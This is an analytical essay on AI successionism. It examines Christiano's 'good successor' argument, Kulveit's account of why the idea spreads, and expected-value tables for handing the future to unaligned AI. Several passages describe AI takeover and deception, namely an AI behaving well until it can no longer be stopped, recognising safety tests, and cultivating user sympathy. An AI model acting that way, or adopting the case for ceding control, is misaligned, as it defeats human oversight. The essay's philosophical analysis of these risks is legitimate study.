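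He also argues that people alive today have no right to make such a decision for all potential future humans, and that extinction would betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here. These arguments are weaker. Choosing to continue humanity also affects potential beings, the AIs who would otherwise exist. And our ancestors wanted many things that we don't feel bound to preserve, such as the survival of their religions and kingdoms.

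Someone might instead object to extinction out of attachment to humanity itself. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the writer Erik Hoel says that keeping humanity human is an obvious goal that many people who plan for the long-term future ignore. Shiller regards such attachment as a bias similar to favoring one's own race or sex.

But attachments aren't always prejudices. A mother wouldn't exchange her child for a happier one, and she can refuse without thinking that other children matter less. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something better. Someone who agrees can oppose human extinction for the same reason they would oppose knocking down an old cathedral to build a slightly more beautiful one.

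Cohen's principle gives us a reason to keep humans around, but it is much less clear that it gives humans a claim to distant galaxies, where no humans live yet. That reason would also be weaker if resources were so scarce that preserving humanity meant preventing an enormous number of better lives. The principle supports accepting some loss for the sake of what already exists, and people will disagree about how much.

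### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit mainly tries to explain why successionism might become popular whether or not it is true. He thinks people more easily believe ideas that relieve a mental conflict, and that AI creates several such conflicts. Many people who build advanced AI have heard that it might destroy humanity, yet they want to see themselves as good. It is sad to think that machines will make human achievements obsolete, and frightening to think about extinction. People also like to be on the winning side, and they have learned from the last few centuries to associate new technology with progress. Successionism resolves all of these conflicts because it lets people see the builders as heroes and the loss of humanity as a good outcome.

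On his account, people assemble the idea from older ones, including pessimism about humanity (such as guilt over how we treat animals and the environment), the fight against racism, stories about the march of history, and admiration for strength. He adds that AIs may spread such ideas themselves. A chatbot that claims to be conscious and bonds closely with its user is more likely to get the user's help, whereas companies train their official assistants to seem harmless.

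He offers no measurements to show that these pressures led anyone to become a successionist. Moravec published his book in 1988, long before the present rush to build AI, and the merit of Shiller's arguments doesn't depend on whether anyone finds them comforting. David Shapiro (2026) writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that he used to believe in succession and now rejects it, but still finds the arguments for it compelling.

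If Kulveit is right, it is little evidence for a worthy successor that many AI developers come to believe their work will produce one, since they might believe this even if it were false. But the same point applies to their critics, because a person who thinks that AI will kill everyone unless she helps to stop it can also see herself as a hero.

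## When handing the future to an unaligned AI could be right

A person can reject the usual arguments for successionism and still think some unaligned AIs would use the future well. In his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", Paul Christiano, who used to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, asked which ones would. His best guess was that this was the highest-impact question in moral philosophy.

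He thinks people should build aligned AI if they can, and that an unaligned AI that flourished on its own terms could be a backup plan. If forced to guess, he would say it could recover about 25% of the expected value we lose by building unaligned AI. He adds that more thought could move this figure to 0% or above 90%.

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. He mostly sets aside what would happen to people on Earth and asks whether we would appreciate what the AI did with the other stars and galaxies. A competent aligned AI easily qualifies, because people who hand the world to it don't really give up control, but the question is hard for AIs that aren't trying to do what we want.

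### Deserving care and deserving control

Just as a newborn baby is a moral patient but isn't fit to govern a country, an AI that can suffer has a claim to decent treatment but not necessarily to control of the future. Christiano worries that compassionate people will confuse the two claims. They may argue that we should care about an AI's welfare in a way that implies we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do.

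Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, also separate the danger of creating unaligned AIs that threaten humanity from the danger of mistreating AIs that merit moral consideration.

An AI could also be a good successor without being a moral patient. Suppose it feels nothing but wants the universe to contain a great variety of happy and interesting lives, and is good at creating them. Its preferences would add a great deal of value to the future even though it has no experiences of its own. Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter far more than its experiences in the long run, because its preferences determine what else will exist.

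He sees a real risk that people will sympathize too much with AI, because developers will be able to train AIs to attract sympathy. An AI with worthless goals might seem more human than people do, and anyone who doubted that it should be in charge would look like a moral monster. He accepts that people can also treat creatures that deserve sympathy terribly. To avoid both mistakes, he proposes that we find out what kind of AI we are building, and act compassionately while we are unsure whether it can suffer.

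### The golden rule

Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors, mainly because of the golden rule that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us. He wants to help people in extreme poverty even if they can offer him nothing in return, largely because he would want their help if the positions were reversed. He has similar intuitions about aliens, and would hesitate to let the people of Earth exploit the people of Alpha Centauri.

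Our relationship with an unaligned AI might resemble our relationship with aliens. We start with all the power, but only because we got here first. If we use it to keep any unaligned AI from taking over, we may run a serious risk of extinction, or of building an AI that nobody is happy with. A good cosmic citizen might prefer to hand the world to an unaligned AI that is strange but decent.

Christiano would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilizations as we did, because we would have no reason to think ourselves more deserving than the AI. He admits that real AIs almost certainly differ from us in ways that make the comparison confusing.

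### A simulated civilization

To remove those differences, he imagines a way of building AI that he calls "completely insane". People run a simulation of Earth and keep restarting it until evolution produces an intelligent species with a civilization. When this civilization is slightly less mature than ours, the people running the simulation show its members the real world and give them control of it.

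This makes sense only if the newcomers are less likely than we are to destroy themselves, which Christiano thinks is plausible. They run on computers, so an ecological disaster would not kill them. They could also think much faster than we do, so the AIs they built would have less of a speed advantage over them and would be easier to supervise.

If every civilization followed this plan, each would give up its own world and get another from whoever was simulating it. Christiano compares this to a shuffle. If 100 civilizations each faced a 10% risk of extinction and kept control, about 90 would survive. If they shuffled instead, all 100 would end up with a world, provided the newcomers faced no further risk.

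Some civilizations would refuse to give up their own world but gladly accept someone else's. The table shows what happens if half of the 100 civilizations and half of all simulated civilizations are willing to take part.

| What the willing civilizations do | Worlds run by willing civilizations | Worlds run by unwilling ones | Empty worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their own worlds | 45 | 45 | 10 |
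| Hand over to any simulated civilization | 25 | 70 | 5 |
| Hand over only to willing ones | 50 | 45 | 5 |

If nice civilizations give worlds away indiscriminately, some will go to mean civilizations. Christiano proposes that the simulators test a civilization before releasing it, to see whether it would itself hand over control rather than risk extinction. The test has to seem real, so the people taking it must believe that they evolved naturally.

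The test also has to detect more than a willingness to hand over the world. A civilization that would give its world to anyone is a poor choice, because choosing it amounts to choosing a civilization at random. The simulators want a civilization that would run a similar test on the next one, and they have to predict whether it would without simulating everything it would do. Christiano thinks they could do this by simulating individuals and small groups making the relevant decisions, which would take little compute. One commenter doubted this because we know very little about how alien societies would work, and suggested that predicting their choices might be about as hard as aligning an AI.

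### Why hand over to strangers?

Another commenter distinguished two ways in which an AI could be a good successor. It is directly good if we would approve of what it does with the universe. It is indirectly good if our policy of handing control to AIs like it is correlated with distant civilizations handing control to minds like ours. Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about indirectly good successors, though he found the distinction muddled.

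Value fragility is a much weaker objection to indirectly good successors than to directly good ones. Suppose you place no value on what the newcomers do with your world. If everyone follows the plan, people with your values still get a world elsewhere, and they are safer there than they would have been at home.

But handing over your world doesn't physically cause anyone far away to do the same. The argument therefore appeals most to people who accept updateless decision theory, under which you should follow the policy you would have chosen before learning which position you were in. Before you knew whether you would be the simulator or the simulated, you would have wanted simulators to be generous.

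Christiano thinks the argument should also persuade causal decision theorists, who consider only what their own actions bring about. They can't be sure they aren't in a simulation themselves, with someone outside testing how nice they are. If they are, trying to hand over control gets them out. He notes that this depends on how well the testers can read people's intentions, since a civilization might look nice and then break its side of the bargain.

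These arguments may also count the same consideration twice. Someone who already cares about aliens for their own sake might end up nicer to them than she should be if she adds a reason from decision theory. Christiano partly agrees. He accepts that if decision theory explains why the golden rule appeals to us, that appeal is weaker evidence that we value aliens for their own sake.

Rerunning evolution could create an enormous number of suffering animals, and the testers would have to decide what to do with the civilizations that failed. Christiano regards the plan as a hopelessly impractical way to build AI, and uses it only to argue that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors.

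He then asks whether life on the simulated planets would be worth less if they were 10% smaller than real ones, or if the designers chose some of the random events in evolution to help intelligence appear sooner. His weak intuition is that such details don't make a big moral difference, so if there are any good successors, there are probably many. That seems right for small changes, but a language model differs from a simulated civilization in much larger ways. For example, it has no ancestors who raised children or kept promises to their neighbors. Even if each small change is harmless, we can't assume that many of them together would be.

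### Is this alignment by another route?

Some readers objected that the simulated civilization is not really an example of a valuable unaligned AI, because you would hand the world to it only because you expected it to have fairly decent values. In their view, an unaligned AI is morally valuable only when it is actually aligned, whether or not anyone designed it that way.

This is partly a dispute about what "aligned" means. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An assistant that buys you apples because it wrongly thinks you prefer them to oranges is aligned in this sense, because it is trying to please you. The simulated civilization is unaligned, because its members have their own plans and may never have thought about yours. Someone who uses "aligned" to mean "has values that lead to good results" will classify both cases the other way.

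The objection is still right that Christiano's example does not show that an AI with arbitrary values could create a good future. One commenter argued that a good successor has to come from a process that roughly copies human values, such as a rerun of evolution or a nearly successful attempt at alignment. If so, the simulated civilization fits Yudkowsky's view better than it first seems to, although its values come from a history similar to humanity's rather than from humans themselves.

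But an indirectly good successor needs much less in common with us. It has to cooperate with civilizations that would cooperate with it, and it could do that while wanting things we find pointless. The example also suggests that researchers could try to recognize minds that already have good enough values, instead of trying to give an AI the right ones. Christiano points out that this might be much easier or much harder than alignment.

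### What people could check first

Daniel Faggella's "worthy successor" standard for the same decision is based on the successor's own qualities. In *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, an interview with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Faggella presents his series as a search for the posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". According to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, these qualities include greater capability and intelligence. At his symposium, he also stressed consciousness.

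Capability and intelligence are the easiest of these to check, because researchers can give an AI problems in science, engineering or planning and compare its answers with those of experts. But by the orthogonality thesis, we can infer very little from high scores about what the AI would do if it controlled a galaxy, since a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer would also score well.

Nobody knows how to test whether an AI is conscious, and even a perfect test would show only that the AI was a moral patient, not that it would create a good future. A conscious sadist would pass, and so would a conscious mind that wanted to replay one moment forever.

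People would have to infer from indirect evidence whether an AI deserves to steer the future. Their feelings about being replaced by it would be weak evidence, because an AI trained to be charming could make them feel good about that whatever its goals were.

Christiano's requirement that a successor be nice is more promising, because researchers can observe how an AI treats others, for example by giving it chances to break promises or exploit someone weaker. However, his simulated people don't know that anyone is testing them, whereas an AI that has read about safety tests may realize that it is in one. An AI that kept every promise might also still fill distant galaxies with something worthless, because none of its promises ruled that out.

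People might instead try to check whether an AI reasons well about ethics, and then trust its conclusions. An episode of Forethought's ForeCast discusses whether we could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, since we would have to judge work beyond our ability. One idea in the episode is to give AIs different principles for forming beliefs and see whether they reach the same answers. Agreement would be some evidence, but AIs trained on much of the same text might agree because they share mistakes. Fin Moorhouse doubts that AIs could repeatedly evaluate their own reasoning as reliably as this would require.

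The episode also raises the opposite danger, that people will reject moral conclusions that seem weird and lock in something mediocre. If the best future would seem bizarre to us, accepting only successors with familiar values would rule out the best ones as well as the worst.

### The ratio that decides

Suppose that a future run by humans with aligned AI is worth H, a future run by an unaligned AI is worth U, and extinction is worth 0. Suppose also that trying to secure the human future carries a 10% risk of extinction. Trying then has an expected value of 0.9H, so handing the future to the unaligned AI is better only if U is greater than 0.9H.

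| H | U | Value of accepting the risk | Value of handing over | U divided by H | Highest risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.95 | 5% |

In the top row, humans would make fairly good use of the future and the AI would waste nearly all of it, so people should accept almost any risk of extinction to stay in charge. In the bottom row, humans would also waste nearly all of it, and the small improvement from keeping them in charge does not justify a 10% risk of extinction.

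In the middle row, the human future is worth 0.1, the top of MacAskill's range, and the AI's future is worth 25% of that, which is Christiano's guess. This is well below the 90% that a good successor needs. Christiano could therefore think that unaligned AI would save a substantial part of the future's value and still refuse to hand the future to a typical unaligned AI.

The follow-up essay *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* criticizes Christiano for giving little support for his figure of 10%. We don't need to settle on that figure, because the same calculation works for any extinction risk r. Handing over is better when U/H is greater than 1 − r. At a risk of 50%, an AI would only need to be more than half as good as humans.

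The choice therefore depends on how U compares with H, not on whether U is small. Suppose you first rate the human future at 0.5 and the AI's at 0.4, then read Yudkowsky and decide that both are worth only a tenth as much. They are now 0.05 and 0.04, and the ratio is still 0.8. You expect a much worse future, but you have no more reason to keep the AI out of power. Fragility counts against AI succession only if it reduces the value of AI-run futures by a larger proportion than human-run ones. Human-run futures may also fall far short of the best, so showing this requires separate evidence about how close each group's values are to the right ones.

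Someone who is unsure which row is correct should usually act as if it were the top one, because handing over loses 0.44 if the top row is correct and gains only 0.001 if the bottom row is. Even if the top row had a probability of just 0.3%, accepting the risk would have a higher expected value than handing over. This assumes that the best feasible future matters equally in both cases. If the rows reflect different moral views, rather than different predictions about humans and AIs, it is much less clear how to compare them.

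### When failure does not mean extinction

Christiano's gamble has only two outcomes, but an attempt to build aligned AI could also fail by producing an unaligned AI that takes over. The value of the future would then depend on what that AI does with it, and may not be zero.

Suppose the attempt has a 90% chance of success, a 2% chance of extinction and an 8% chance of an AI takeover worth as much as a deliberate handover. With the numbers in the bottom row, the attempt is worth 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.019, or about 0.0195, slightly more than the 0.019 from handing over. If there were no chance of extinction, handing over would make sense only if the AI's future were better than the human one.

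An AI that takes over by accident might be worse than one that people had chosen carefully. It might also kill everyone alive, which matters to people for reasons that estimates of the value of distant galaxies leave out. But those who recommend a handover to avoid risk should explain what the risk is, because there is little point in handing over control to avoid the risk of losing it to a similar AI.

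### Reversibility and waiting

Even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned one, because humans who stay in charge can think for another thousand years and still hand over control later. If they hand it over first and then discover a mistake, they may have no way to correct it. He adds that people get to build AI only once, so they won't be able to correct their hopes through experience.

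This could reverse the decision in the bottom row. Suppose the AI's future is equally likely to be worth 0.03 or 0.008, so that handing over now has an expected value of U = 0.019. Humans could instead wait and accept the 10% risk. If they survive and learn which figure is right, they can hand over if it is 0.03 and otherwise keep their own future, worth 0.02. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.02), or 0.0225.

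Waiting is better than handing over at once only if people can learn which figure is right and are likely enough to act on what they learn. If no amount of study could tell them, waiting would be worth only 0.018. If they could find out, but there was only a 20% chance that they would give up power when the evidence favored the AI, waiting would be worth 0.0189, just below the value of handing over at once.

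People could also hand over only some decisions, or do so for a limited time. Forethought asks whether leaving important moral decisions to AIs would lock in their choices, help someone seize power, or work less well than a system that combined humans and AIs. An arrangement people could really cancel would be much less risky than a permanent one. But an AI with bad goals would have a reason to behave well until cancelling became impossible, so a successful trial would not prove that the AI could be trusted.

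### Other life might use the resources

Extinction might be worth more than zero if other minds would later use what we left behind. In its introduction to an interview with Christiano, 80,000 Hours considers it quite possible that intelligent life would evolve again on Earth many millions of years after humans died out. If there is a 50% chance that a later civilization would achieve as much as humans, extinction is worth 0.01 in the bottom row. Accepting the 10% risk is then worth 0.018 + 0.001 = 0.019, the same as handing over. If a later civilization is more likely than that, or would achieve more, humans should take the risk.

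One commenter on Christiano's essay went further and argued that an AI that expands everywhere and creates nothing of value would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed all humans, if aliens with morally valuable lives might someday reach the same galaxies. The AI would take galaxies that the war would leave for those aliens.

How humanity dies out matters because a plague might leave other animals to evolve, whereas an AI that killed everyone and then settled the universe would leave nothing for anyone else. Human expansion could also deprive aliens of resources, so the same loss should be counted in H unless our descendants would share.

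### If the AI's future could be worse than nothing

The case for AI weakens if its future might contain vast suffering. Suppose there is a 99% chance that an AI's future is worth 0.02, the same as the human one, and a 1% chance that it is worth −1, as bad as the best feasible future is good. Its expected value is then 0.0098, about half the expected value if humans accept the 10% risk.

If humans were equally likely to create such a disaster, H would also fall to 0.0098, and the AI would again qualify as a good successor. Humans have some sympathy for those who suffer, which is a reason to expect fewer such disasters under their control. But they also farm animals by the billion, and might treat digital minds no better.

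If U is negative and H is positive, an empty universe is better than handing over, so humans should accept any risk of extinction to keep control. If both are negative, the ratio of U to H is misleading. With H at −0.01 and U at −0.0095, the ratio is 0.95, which looks high enough for a handover. But keeping control and accepting the 10% risk of extinction has an expected value of −0.009, which is less bad than U, because extinction would now prevent more suffering than happiness.
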